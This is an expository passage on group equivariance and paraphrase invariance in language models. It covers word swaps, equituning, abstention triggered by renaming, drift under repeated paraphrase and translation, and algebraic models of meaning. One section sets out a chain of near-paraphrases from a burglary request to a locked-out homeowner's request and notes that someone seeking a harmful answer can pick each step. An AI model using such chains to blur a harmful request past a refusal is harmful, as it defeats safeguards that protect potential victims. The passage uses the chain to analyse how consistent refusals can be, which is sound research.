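Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, put the symmetry in the training data rather than in the network. They describe a vocabulary by the type of each word and by which symbols correspond to each other, as the word "yellow" corresponds to the colour in a picture. If this information is enough to decide whether an example is correct, then any replacement of symbols that preserves it turns a correct example into another correct one, because the replacement changes nothing that the decision depends on.

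Their example shows why the transformation has to be a swap. A picture contains one yellow and one green object, and the question is "How many green objects are there?" The answer is 1. If we exchange yellow and green in both the picture and the question, the answer is still 1. If we only change green to yellow, the picture has two yellow objects and the old answer is wrong. This one-way replacement merges the two colours, so it cannot be undone.

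Akyürek and Andreas found the types and correspondences automatically from the training data, then added swapped examples during training. On a test of questions about pictures with new combinations of shape and colour, swapping raised accuracy from 73.3% to 85.9%, while one-way replacement reached 84.4%. On a test that translates sentences into logical formulas, both methods raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, while specialised systems reached 98% or more. The theory predicts which examples are safe to add, but in practice swapping was only slightly better than one-way replacement. Augmentation also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will handle swapped inputs consistently.

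The next step was to apply the group to a finished model. Equivariant fine-tuning, or equituning, takes a pretrained model M and uses the average from the first section with the inverse applied to each output:

M_G(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹·M(g·x), with the sum over all g in G.

Baltaji, Basu and Varshney (2023), in *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks*, applied this to GPT-2 with three swaps: man and woman, Black and White, straight and gay. Each swap can be on or off, so the group has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members, and the full average requires eight runs of the model. They also proposed a method that handles the three swaps separately, so that computation grows with the sum, 2 + 2 + 2, instead of the product. This method is less expressive than the full average. The researchers had GPT-2 continue prompts about people from these demographic groups, and used a classifier to rate how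 favourable the sentences were. Both methods reduced the differences between the demographic groups and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

This is the word-swap work that comes closest to a safety requirement, because it asks for equal treatment of people who differ in a listed attribute. But people still have to write the word lists, and a program that blindly exchanges "straight" and "gay" will also do so in "a straight line". The swap is still invertible, but the sentence no longer makes sense. White and Cotterell see this need to specify the group as a key obstacle to using equivariant networks outside artificial datasets.

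### Renaming as a reason not to answer

Renaming applies the same idea to names instead of verbs. Pei and colleagues describe the renaming of program variables as a permutation of the vocabulary. Names of people and companies have to be replaced one-to-one, because turning a text about Alice and Bob into one about Bob and Bob loses the information about who did what.

Renaming is a symmetry of some tasks but not others. If we replace P&G with an invented company in "Who is the CEO of P&G?", the original answer is no longer true. But if the task is to answer only from a supplied passage, renaming consistently in the question and the passage should leave the answer the same except for the new names. A model that answers from memory will tend to violate this symmetry.

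Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, use the failure as a signal that the model should abstain, meaning that it should decline to answer. Their method works with existing models and needs no training:

1. Ask the model the original question with its passage, and record the answer.
2. Find the names of people, organisations and places, and the dates, and replace each with a numbered placeholder.
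3. Fill the placeholders with invented names of the same type, such as "Elian Voss" for a person. Do this three times with different names.
4. Ask the model each of the three new versions, and translate the names in its answers back.
5. Keep the original answer if at least two of the three agree with it. Otherwise abstain.

In one of their cases, the question was which position Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage said only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" and gave the same answer on five repeated runs, so a method that looks for inconsistency between runs would not have flagged the answer. When the names were replaced with invented ones, the model twice replied that the passage did not contain the information, and the system abstained.

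On a dataset in which no question has an answer in its passage, GPT-5.1 abstained 5% of the time without the method and 70% of the time with it. It hardly ever abstained on two other datasets, where its accuracy rose by at most two points. Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which two competing methods tended not to abstain. Their method abstained on 71% of these, and the two competitors on 9% and 11%. This comparison is unfair because the researchers chose questions on which the competitors fail. A fairer comparison is with the best of the other methods, which abstained on 31%.

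A further experiment compared different ways of changing the names. When invented names replaced the real ones, GPT-5.1's answers before and after the change agreed in 80% of cases where the passage supported the answer and 22% where it did not. When only the wording of each mention changed, the figures were 81% and 80%. Rewording was useless for telling the two cases apart because the model could still draw on what it had learned about the real people and companies. Other real names worked less well than invented ones, at 69% and 48%. All names are interchangeable in the algebra, so the advantage of invented names comes from what the model has learned.

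The symmetry is least reliable for dates. Swapping two dates also swaps which event came first, so the correct answer to a question about the order of events may change. Nguyen and colleagues had people rate how well the new texts preserved the relations in the originals, and the average was 4.61 out of 5. They tested only English and expect the method to suit questions about named things better than, say, mathematics.

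### What these changes have in common

Each of these changes is a one-to-one rearrangement or exchange, so a change of the same kind undoes it. A program can make the change without understanding the text, once it has the boundaries of the list, the dependence graph or a table of names. But people must first decide that the order of a list is irrelevant or that two words belong to the same class. The changes can also be combined. If a question has 24 orderings of its four options and 4 cyclic shifts of a class of four verbs, it has 24 × 4 = 96 versions, and the same network can be equivariant to both groups.

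This leaves few invertible transformations, and they cover few of the requirements in a safety specification. In the request about the migraine drug, group equivariance could guarantee that the recommendation does not depend on the order of "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in the prompt. But reordering lists or exchanging names cannot turn "Should I take it?" into "Is it a good idea?", or "works for 60% of patients" into "does not work for 40%".

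## Testing paraphrase, translation and reframing against the conditions for a group

People turn "Should I take it?" into "Is it a good idea?" without thinking, so it may seem that a careful enough set of rules could make a group out of such rewordings. One way to find out is to take some ordinary changes of wording and check them one condition at a time. To work in the averaging proof and keep the meaning intact, a transformation of text should

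- give a result for every text,
- give one definite result, the same each time,
- have an inverse that recovers the original text,
- combine with any other transformation in the set to give one that is also in the set, and
- preserve the meaning in every context where it applies.

We include the last item, which is not part of the definition of a group, because we want invariance only under changes that preserve meaning, even if other changes also satisfy the group conditions.

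### One result for every text

The rule for forming the passive comes close to meeting the conditions for a group. It turns "My neighbour poisoned the dog" into "The dog was poisoned by my neighbour". A group action must also return something for texts the rule doesn't apply to, such as "The dog slept", a shopping list or half a line of code, but we can leave these unchanged. If the rule also turns passives back into actives, applying it twice restores the original, and together with the identity it forms a group of two members, like the swap.

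Free rewording is harder, because a text has many paraphrases and a rule must pick one. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as two sentences with the same meaning and no words in common, and "Don't put things off" would be a third. (Arguably, "stop" implies that the listener is postponing something now, which "avoid" does not.) A language model that samples its tokens will give different paraphrases on different runs. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, therefore describe it as a random map, which assigns to each sentence a probability for every possible next sentence. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, comes close to restoring a single result. But invariance under that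 map covers only the paraphrase that greedy decoding produces, and users will send others.

Translation has the same problem. A German speaker says "Kannst du mir helfen?" to a friend and "Können Sie mir helfen?" to a stranger. The English "Can you help me?" could be either, so a translator into German has to choose between them without knowing whether the listener is a friend or a stranger.

Reframing does better here. Subtraction turns "works for 60% of patients" into "does not work for 40%". But this requires a total, and we can convert lives saved into lives lost in the disease problem only because the text gives the total of 600 people. "The drug has helped many people" gives no total, so it can't be reframed this way.

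### Inverses

Speakers who use the passive usually leave out the agent. "The dog was poisoned" can come from "My neighbour poisoned the dog" or "I poisoned the dog". We can't recover the active sentence from the passive one, so this version of the passive has no inverse. Translating German into English loses information in the same way, since both "du" and "Sie" become "you". A translator could keep the distinction by writing "you (informal)", but ordinary English prompts contain no such marks.

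Geng and colleagues give a small example of a language model doing this. They had Llama 3.1 8B reword "We begin with a prologue" repeatedly, using greedy decoding. It wrote "The story commences with a prologue", then "The narrative begins with a prologue", and kept alternating between these two. The original sentence and "The narrative begins with a prologue" thus had the same paraphrase, and the original never came back. Qwen2.5 7B instead alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", so it acted as a swap on that pair.

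Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the alternating pattern on a larger scale in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds, starting from 1,000 English sentences written by people. They then scored how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical, and six of the models scored between 0.60 and 0.86. They also measured how predictable each version was from the next one. The original sentence was hard to predict from its first paraphrase, but after several rounds the step back was almost as predictable as the step forward. A model's paraphrasing thus becomes nearly invertible once the text has reached phrasings that the model tends to produce. This doesn't help much with real requests, because people write them, and the first paraphrase of human-written text is hard to reverse.

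Even when a change has an exact inverse, a model may make mistakes in applying or undoing it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested models on pairs of editing tasks that undo each other, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them back in order of date. They ran ten such round trips on documents from 52 professions and compared the results with the originals, ignoring harmless changes such as 0.2 kg of butter for 200 g. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 19 models, scored 96.8 out of 100 after one round trip and 80.9 after ten. The three strongest models of spring 2026 lost about 25% of the content on average. Newer models may do better, and 17 of the 19 already preserved everything in Python code. But when a model is used to check whether a rewording can be undone, some of the failures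 will probably be the model's own mistakes.

### Composition

Take four descriptions of the same drug:

1. "The drug helps 51% of patients."
2. "The drug helps just over half of patients."
3. "The drug helps most patients."
4. "The drug usually helps."

A reasonable judge might accept each sentence as a rewording of the one before. Few would accept "usually helps" as a rewording of "helps 51% of patients", because it leads the reader to expect a better drug. The set of acceptable rewordings is therefore not closed under composition. We could close it by adding every combination of its members, but it would then contain the change from "helps 51% of patients" to "usually helps", and a model invariant under the set would have to ignore that change.

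Repeated translation can take a text much further from its source. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated documents out of English and back 100 times, using models with seven to nine billion parameters. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After Llama 3.1 8B had translated it into Thai and back 10 times, the story had become that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock had come loose from it. By round 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock.

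To measure this, the researchers had another model split each version into single claims and check them against the original. Chains through French, German or Dutch lost facts slowly, while Thai was the worst language for both models. When every round passed through four languages, with two models alternating at random, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. Each round starts from the previous version alone, so once the lorry has become a bus, nothing in the model's input shows that this was an error.

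The drift is not inevitable. With nearly all randomness removed from the sampling, the English–French chains lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. The models that Wang and colleagues tested also settled, even when the researchers alternated between models or instructions, but each round in that experiment continued from the most probable of ten candidates. Geng and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini sample freely for 500 rounds from each of 450 sentences. Depending on the kind of text, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds. They counted any difference in the string as new, so many of these sentences may have kept the meaning. The models in all three experiments are small or old, and the rates could be quite different for current ones.

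### Context

Suppose a program exchanges "doctor" and "physician" wherever they occur. It gives one result for every text, and running it twice restores the original, so it satisfies every condition for a group. It also preserves the meaning of most sentences, but it turns the true sentence "The word 'doctor' has six letters" into a false one.

Philosophers have long studied such failures of substitution. W. V. Quine's *Reference and Modality* (1953) gives the example of the painter Giorgione, whose nickname means "big George" and whose family name was Barbarelli. "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but "Barbarelli was so called because of his size" is false, although both names refer to the same man. The sentence's truth depends on which name it uses, even though the name itself is not in quotation marks.

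Reports of what people believe cause a similar problem. Wahle recounts an example from Gottlob Frege in which three lines, a, b and c, join the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides. The point where a meets b is also the point where b meets c, but a pupil can believe that a and b meet at a certain point without believing that b and c meet there. Frege argued in *On Sense and Reference* (1892) that in such reports an expression stands for its sense, the way it presents its object, so two expressions for the same object are not automatically interchangeable.

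Benson Mates argued in *Synonymity* (1950) that replacing a word with a synonym can change whether a sentence is true, even though the two words have the same sense. To adapt his example: nobody doubts that whoever believes that all doctors are doctors believes that all doctors are doctors, but somebody may well doubt that whoever believes that all doctors are doctors believes that all doctors are physicians. Saul Kripke extended the problem to translation in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). His character Pierre grows up in France and comes to think that "Londres est jolie". He later lives in an ugly part of London, doesn't realise that it is the same city, and insists that London is not pretty. If we translate his French sentence in the usual way, as "London is pretty", he seems to contradict himself, though he has made no mistake in logic.

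These cases are ordinary for a language model, because users paste in contracts, quote messages and ask what a witness believed. A program could leave quotations and belief reports unchanged and still be its own inverse, but it would have to recognise every such context, including unmarked ones like Quine's.

Changing a sentence from active to passive is reversible, but it can also change the meaning. "Every patient takes two drugs" allows each patient a different pair, while "Two drugs are taken by every patient" suggests the same pair for all.

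Two texts can also be equivalent in one context but not in another. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen, 2024) studies paraphrases in news interviews. When a guest says "I know they are cruel" and the host answers "You know they are cruel", both sentences attribute the same knowledge to the guest. If one speaker said both, the sentences would be about different people. A table of safe replacements for single sentences could not cover such pairs.

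| Transformation | Result for every text | One result | Inverse | Closed under composition | Preserves meaning in every context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering answer options, for comparison | Yes, if texts without a list stay as they are | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: "both A and B" |
| Passive without the agent | Yes, if other texts stay as they are | Yes, with a fixed rule | No: the agent is gone | Yes: a second use changes nothing | No: who did it may matter |
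| Translation from German to English | Yes, if other texts stay as they are | No: many good translations | No: "du" and "Sie" both become "you" | Yes with a fixed translator; no if any good translation counts | No: quotations, belief reports |
| Exchanging "doctor" and "physician" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: quotations, belief reports |
| Exchanging "works for 60%" and "does not work for 40%" | Yes, if other texts stay as they are | Yes, with a fixed template | Yes | Yes | No: the choice of frame can be informative |
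| Free paraphrase | Yes | No | No | No: small differences add up | No |

The percentage swap meets the conditions for a group surprisingly well. If a developer controls the template and knows that the choice of frame carries no information, averaging over the two versions gives exact invariance to the swap. That invariance wouldn't extend to a user's own description of the same drug.

### Averaging without inverses

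Averaging fails for text without inverses just as it did for the operation that replaces every number with zero. Let t be the passive that drops the agent, and let T = {e, t}. A sentence that is already in this form stays as it is, so tt = t. For x, take "My neighbour poisoned the dog. What should I do?" Then tx is "The dog was poisoned. What should I do?" Let f be the probability that a model advises going to the police, with invented values f(x) = 0.9 and f(tx) = 0.3. The average over T gives

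F(x) = ½(f(x) + f(tx)) = ½(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6

F(tx) = ½(f(tx) + f(ttx)) = ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3

Averaging halves the gap between the two versions but doesn't close it, because multiplying e and t by t gives t twice.

Other weights don't solve the problem. If we give f(x) the weight w and f(tx) the weight 1 − w, then

F(x) − F(tx) = w·(f(x) − f(tx)),

which is zero for every possible f only if w = 0. That amounts to removing the agent from every request before the model reads it. The result is then 0.3 for both versions, and the invariance is exact. It needs no inverse, only tt = t. The price is that the model can never take into account who poisoned the dog.

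This loss does not come from a clumsy construction. "I poisoned the dog" has the same passive as "My neighbour poisoned the dog", so any f that is invariant under t must satisfy

f("My neighbour poisoned the dog") = f("The dog was poisoned") = f("I poisoned the dog").

If a reframing turns a complaint and a confession into the same text, an invariant model has to give both the same answer, although nobody listed them as equivalent. Translation into English similarly turns both "du" and "Sie" into "you", which does no harm for most questions. A transformation without an inverse is acceptable only when the information it removes is irrelevant to the decision.

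### Chains of near-paraphrases

In the dog example, two steps were enough to connect texts that should get different answers. With near-paraphrases, each step may look harmless:

1. "How do I break into a locked house?"
2. "How do I get into a locked house?"
3. "How do I get into a house if the door is locked?"
4. "How do I get into the house if I'm locked out?"
5. "How do I get back into my house when I'm locked out?"

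A burglar might ask the top question, and someone who has lost their keys might ask the bottom one. Some judges would reject the step that introduces "locked out", but one could add more wordings in between.

Write x₀, x₁, …, xₙ for a chain in which a judge accepts each text as a near-paraphrase of the one before. If a model's refusal rate f has to be exactly equal for every accepted pair, then

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ).

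If x₀ is a harmful request and xₙ a harmless one, a model that is exactly invariant across every accepted near-paraphrase must refuse both or help with both, so it cannot refuse only the harmful one.

The obvious remedy is a tolerance. Suppose the refusal rate may change by at most e at each step. Over n steps, it can then change by at most n·e. To refuse the harmful request 95% of the time and the harmless one 5% of the time, the model has to cover a difference of 0.90. With 30 steps this requires

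30·e ≥ 0.90, so e ≥ 0.03.

A tolerance of 0.01 would be impossible to meet, because the rate could then fall only from 0.95 to 0.65. A tolerance of ten percentage points, the margin that Chandramouli and Gernand used for their framing test, is large enough for any chain of nine or more steps. If the model gives a fixed yes or no instead of a rate, the whole change has to happen at a single step, so at least one accepted pair will get opposite decisions.

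The tolerance can vary between steps. If the request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless at 20 of the 30 steps, the tester might allow a change of only 0.005 at each. Those steps then cover at most 0.10 of the difference, and the other ten have to cover at least 0.80, or 0.08 each on average. This seems more sensible than a uniform tolerance, since small differences in wording matter most when a request is borderline.

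A change of 0.03 is also hard to detect in a test. With 200 replies to each wording and a refusal rate near one half, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.05. A model could therefore pass an ordinary test on every neighbouring pair and still treat the two ends of the chain differently.

This argument assumes that such chains exist. The example in which a lorry became a bus is weak evidence, because a competent judge would have rejected that step. The graded rewriting in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, which lost the word "legally" at its second step, is better evidence. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also choose each step carefully, whereas the steps in the translation chains were not chosen that way.

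### Strict sameness of meaning and what judges can detect

A good reply to the chain argument is that exact sameness of meaning is transitive. If x means exactly the same as y, and y exactly the same as z, then x means exactly the same as z. A chain of exact paraphrases therefore never leads from a harmful request to a harmless one. In the chain about the locked house, the meaning changed slightly at some step, and a requirement that covers only exact paraphrases would not apply to that step.

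A definition from Petrache and Trivedi can make the reply precise. They assign a semantic value to each text, and texts with the same value count as having the same meaning. The meaning classes are then exact and do not overlap. All the permutations that keep each text inside its own class form a group, because applying two in sequence gives another such permutation and each has an inverse. The orbits of this group are the meaning classes. A class of three texts, for example, has six permutations.

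This group is of little practical use, because to compute how its members act on a text, one has to know which other texts are in the same class, which is the problem the group was supposed to solve. Petrache and Trivedi note that the functions that assign semantic values are usually not known explicitly. They propose a separate definition of meaning for each task and don't assume a universal one.

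For some tasks such a definition exists. De Zarzà and colleagues treated science problems as equivalent when they had the same correct solutions, which is a transitive relation. The matching definition for refusals would treat requests as equivalent when they deserve the same decision, but this assumes that we can already tell which requests deserve a refusal. A definition based on language alone can be too strict. Wegmann and colleagues point out that full equivalence usually holds only between practically identical strings, and that some scholars deny it for any two different sentences. If those scholars are right, each class of strictly equivalent texts contains only one text, so every model is trivially invariant within it.

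In practice, people or models decide which pairs count as equivalent, and they detect only an approximate relation. Annotation rules are often explicit about this. *PARADE* (2020), a collection of texts about computer science, uses a scale with the levels "completely", "mostly", "roughly" and "not" equivalent, and counts the top two as paraphrases. A relation with a cut-off like this need not be transitive, because two "mostly equivalent" steps can add up to one that is only "roughly equivalent".

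People also disagree about how close in meaning two texts must be to count as paraphrases. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a dataset of 500 question pairs, each rated from −5 to 5 by the same four people. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. Wegmann and colleagues gave their annotators 15 minutes of training and collected 5,581 judgements on 600 pairs from interviews. In one pair, the guest says "Maybe the money will help" and the host replies "It can't hurt, let's put it that way". Nine of 20 annotators called this a paraphrase. The researchers consider both readings plausible, so better instructions might not remove the disagreement.

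Researchers usually report such agreement with kappa or alpha, which are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the three parts of the interview data, alpha was between 0.19 and 0.32. The annotators of the *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (2021) reached an average kappa of 0.41 with each other. For *PARADE*, whose annotators knew the subject, the average was 0.65, but this compares each person with a majority vote that included their own. Judgments of paraphrase can also differ from similarity scores. In *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a researcher in semantics and a student both rejected some pairs with the highest possible similarity score and both accepted some with lower scores.

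Annotators can agree much more when the question is more concrete. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators judged whether two prompts call for the same evaluation task and reached a kappa of 0.78. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had already screened these prompts for sameness of meaning, while the interview pairs included many difficult cases. Still, the result suggests asking judges whether two requests call for the same decision rather than whether they "mean the same".

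Model judges are themselves sensitive to paraphrase, which makes them awkward tools for measuring paraphrase invariance. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 of them on four tasks, such as rating how coherent a text is. On almost every task, rewording the instructions reduced a judge's agreement with itself more than repeating the identical instructions did. Laban and colleagues also tried GPT 5.4 as a judge of whether two documents had the same content, but its scores correlated only moderately with those from programs written for each type of document.

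### Too much and too little invariance

Reducing one kind of error in an image classifier can increase another. An ordinary classifier is too sensitive, so a change in the pixels that no person would notice can flip its answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) studied classifiers that had been made robust to such changes, and found that these defences made the opposite error, excessive invariance, worse. Some small pixel changes turned the picture into a different object for human viewers, but the robust classifiers kept their old answer.

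The same cause applies to text. A judge's acceptance only approximates sameness of meaning, just as pixel distance only approximates the difference that people see. A model that ignores every change inside the approximate boundary will therefore ignore some that matter. A model trained to satisfy lenient judges may treat "break into" like "get back into", while strict judges leave most of the rewordings that users send outside the requirement. How far this trade-off extends to refusals must be tested, and it may depend on how close a request is to the limit.

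The chains arise because the requirement applies to every text, including every rewording of a rewording. A tester can avoid them by comparing a fixed list of versions with a single original, as in the specification for the migraine drug. A person can then read the whole list and check that the right decision is the same for every version. As long as the lists for a harmful and a harmless request don't overlap, a model can be exactly invariant within each list and still make opposite decisions for the two requests. However, the specification doesn't cover any wording that is not on a list.

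## Attempts to describe sameness of meaning with algebra

Several researchers have looked for an algebra that could extend a few known paraphrases to wordings that nobody has listed.

### Meanings as orbits

Semantic parsing means converting a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, such as a logical formula. Kiddon and Domingos (2014), in *Symmetry-Based Semantic Parsing*, object that researchers do not agree on what this representation should look like, and that having people write one for every training sentence is expensive. They propose instead to represent a sentence's meaning by the set of all sentences it can be turned into without changing that meaning. If the changes form a group, this set is an orbit.

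Their definitions apply to constituents, the words and phrases that make up a sentence. A syntactic transformation replaces constituents by others so that every sentence remains a sentence. Replacing "sunshine" with "pizza" qualifies, although it changes the meaning. Replacing "sunshine" with "enjoys" does not, because the result is no longer a sentence. A symmetry is a syntactic transformation that has an inverse and leaves the meaning of every constituent as it was. Their example is the cycle

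happy → glad → jolly → happy,

which turns "William is happy" into "William is glad". Running the cycle backwards undoes it. Another symmetry moves a clause, from "William is glad when it is sunny" to "When it is sunny, William is glad". All the symmetries of a language form a group, and Kiddon and Domingos state that each orbit of this group corresponds to exactly one meaning.

To work out which orbit a sentence belongs to, they use probabilities. Suppose a speaker wants to report that a certain man wore his sunglasses. Each word has an orbit of its own, made up of its synonyms, and Kiddon and Domingos give the synonyms these probabilities:

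- William 0.2, Bill 0.8
- wore 0.6, donned 0.4
- sunglasses 0.7, shades 0.3

The speaker picks one word from each line independently, so "Bill wore shades" has probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144. There are eight such sentences, and their probabilities add up to 1. The passive adds eight more, such as "Sunglasses were worn by Bill". Passive sentences put the words in a different order, so one product no longer describes the whole orbit, and the speaker has to pick active or passive before picking the words. If one sentence in ten is passive, the probability of "Bill wore shades" drops to 0.9 × 0.144, or about 0.130, and that of "Shades were worn by Bill" is about 0.014.

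This scheme is attractive because a few symmetries can generate many paraphrases. A sentence of ten words with one synonym each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 wordings, and ten swaps generate them all. A program could learn the swaps from pairs of sentences that people have marked as equivalent. From "Bill wore shades" and "Bill donned shades", it would infer that "wore" and "donned" are interchangeable, and could then swap them in new sentences. Kiddon and Domingos hoped that such combinations would give "an unprecedented degree of immunity to syntactic variation". They did not test the idea, and their procedure for finding the most probable orbit considers only orbits the program has already encountered. To allow for new meanings, they suggest reserving some probability for an unseen orbit.

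### The cycle in context

The cycle fails on "I'm happy to help". The first step gives "I'm glad to help", which is fine, but the second gives "I'm jolly to help", which no English speaker would say. The cycle also turns "a jolly good meal" into "a happy good meal". By Kiddon and Domingos's definition, it is therefore not a syntactic transformation of English, because it turns some sentences into strings that are not English sentences.

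We could repair it by making the transformation depend on context. The full cycle would apply after "William is", only "happy" and "glad" would change places before "to help", and "happy birthday" would stay as it is. This transformation still has an inverse, because it never alters the surrounding words that determine which rule applies. But someone now has to specify which words are interchangeable in each context. As these distinctions become finer, the specification gets closer to a list of whole sentences, and we lose the advantage of describing 1,024 wordings with ten swaps.

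The sunglasses example has a similar problem. "Bill donned shades at noon" means that he put them on at noon, while "Bill wore shades at noon" doesn't specify how long he had been wearing them. Treating such near-paraphrases as equivalent can spread errors because a group is closed under composition. Suppose the training data wrongly equate a request about breaking into a house with a request about getting back into one's own. If each request has 1,000 other wordings, composition equates every wording of one with every wording of the other, so this single bad pair creates about a million false equivalences. Kiddon and Domingos would add only the transformations that score best on the data, so a rare error might not get through, but a common one, such as equating "wore" with "donned", probably would.

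### A group for any classes whatever

Kiddon and Domingos are nevertheless right that, if meaning classes do not overlap, there is a group whose orbits are those classes. One such group contains all the permutations that keep every text within its class, but the integers under addition can also act on the texts with the same orbits.

Take six texts that fall into three meaning classes, and let σ be the operation that replaces each text by the next one in its class:

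| Text | Next text under σ |
|---|---|
| "Should I take it?" | "Is it a good idea?" |
| "Is it a good idea?" | "Do you recommend it?" |
| "Do you recommend it?" | "Should I take it?" |
| "Does it hurt?" | "Is it painful?" |
| "Is it painful?" | "Does it hurt?" |
| "Thanks." | "Thanks." |

Every text appears exactly once in the right-hand column, so σ has an inverse. Applying σ six times returns every text to itself. The operations "apply σ n times", for n from 0 to 5, therefore form a six-member group whose orbits are the three classes. Averaging a model's answer probabilities over this group gives the same result for every wording in a class. If a model answers "yes" to the first three wordings with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 for each of them.

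The same construction covers all texts. A text is a finite string of characters from a finite set, so we can put all texts in one long list, the short ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Each meaning class then has a list of its own, t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on. If the class is finite, σ runs through it in a circle as before. If it is infinite, σ follows the path

… → t₅ → t₃ → t₁ → t₀ → t₂ → t₄ → …,

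which reaches every member and gives each one exactly one predecessor and one successor. Now let the integer n act on a text by applying σ n times, or its inverse if n is negative. Zero changes nothing, and applying σ first n times and then m times is the same as applying it m + n times. This satisfies both conditions for an action, and the orbits are exactly the meaning classes.

The argument works for any division of texts into classes, even one unrelated to meaning. If we put all texts with an even number of letters in one class and all others in a second, those classes would also be the orbits of an action of the integers. So the statement that meanings are the orbits of some group is true of any language in which meanings divide the texts into classes. By contrast, measurements could have refuted the statement that a molecule's energy is invariant under rotation. Kiddon and Domingos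 make one claim about language that could be false, which is that a modest number of changes to words and phrases generates the group, and "happy to help" is evidence against it.

A single operation σ and its repetitions can replace the enormous permutation group, but σ is no easier to use, because computing it is about as hard as deciding which texts mean the same, which is what the model was supposed to learn. If we had a program that computes σ, we could check whether x and y mean the same by applying σ and its inverse to x repeatedly until y appears. If the class is infinite and y is not in it, the search never ends, so it can confirm sameness of meaning but not rule it out. Conversely, a reliable test for sameness of meaning would let us search the long list for the other members of a class, and so compute σ for any infinite class.

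A program can rotate a molecule's coordinates without using any chemistry, but paraphrase lacks a group action that a program can compute from the text without first determining what the text means.

### Rules that build long outputs from short ones

Petrache and Trivedi give up the group but keep the idea of a short rule that holds for a great many texts. Let T be a system that converts one string into another, such as one that translates the commands of SCAN, the small test language from 2018, into actions. A generalized grammar rule has the form

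T(A) = B₀ T(A₁) B₁ … T(Aₖ) Bₖ.

Here A is an input pattern with blanks x₁, x₂ and so on. The patterns A₁ to Aₖ use the same blanks and are no longer than A, and the B's are fixed pieces of output, which may be empty. The rule thus specifies how to put together the output for a long input from the outputs for its parts. Two such rules cover the words "and" and "after":

T(x₁ and x₂) = T(x₁) T(x₂)

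T(x₁ after x₂) = T(x₂) T(x₁)

By these rules "walk and jump" becomes WALK JUMP, and "walk after jump" becomes JUMP WALK.

Word swaps cannot express this difference, as Gordon and colleagues had already recognised for their own model. Suppose that exchanging "and" for "after" in the command always corresponded to one fixed permutation of the output words. For "walk and jump", the permutation would have to replace WALK by JUMP to turn WALK JUMP into JUMP WALK. For "walk and run", it would have to replace WALK by RUN to turn WALK RUN into RUN WALK, but a fixed permutation always replaces WALK by the same word.

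Together, the two rules also imply something about paraphrase. If we exchange the blanks in the second rule, we get

T(x₂ after x₁) = T(x₁) T(x₂) = T(x₁ and x₂).

A system that obeys both rules must therefore give "jump after walk" and "walk and jump" the same output, and likewise for any other commands in the blanks. This is invariance under a genuine rewording, derived from rules that a program can apply without understanding the commands. Unlike a swap, a rule can also change the length of a text. Petrache and Trivedi take an example from an artificial language that Lake and Baroni published in 2023, in which "zup" stands for green and the word "blicket" doubles whatever comes before it:

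T(x blicket) = T(x) T(x)

So "zup blicket" means "green green". Lake and Baroni found that ordinary networks can imitate people's use of such a language fairly well when trained for that skill. This is evidence that networks can learn to follow rules of this form, though the researchers wrote the language's rules themselves.

Even in a toy language, the rules can conflict. If the blanks may contain any string, "walk and run after jump" has two outputs. Applying the rule for "and" first gives WALK JUMP RUN, while applying the rule for "after" first gives JUMP WALK RUN, so no system can satisfy both rules. Restricting what may go into the blanks, which the definition allows, or adding brackets removes the conflict. Computer scientists call a set of rewriting rules confluent if the order of applying them does not affect the final result. However, Mimram cites a result by Squier that one cannot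 always convert a finite set of rules into an equivalent confluent one.

English is harder still. Replacing "x₁ and x₂" with "x₂ after x₁" preserves the meaning of "She locked the door and left". But the same replacement turns "Don't take this pill and drink alcohol" into "Don't drink alcohol after you take this pill", which no longer warns against drinking first.

### Measuring how far a rule is from holding

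Because most rules of this kind have exceptions, Petrache and Trivedi propose to measure how badly a system breaks a rule. For every way of filling the blanks, they compare the two sides of the equation by their edit distance, the number of changes to single symbols that it takes to turn one string into the other. They then add up these distances with weights:

Err = Σ e^(−βL) · n^(−L) · distance

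In this formula, L is the total length of the strings in the blanks, n is the number of symbols in the input vocabulary, and β is a positive number that the user chooses.

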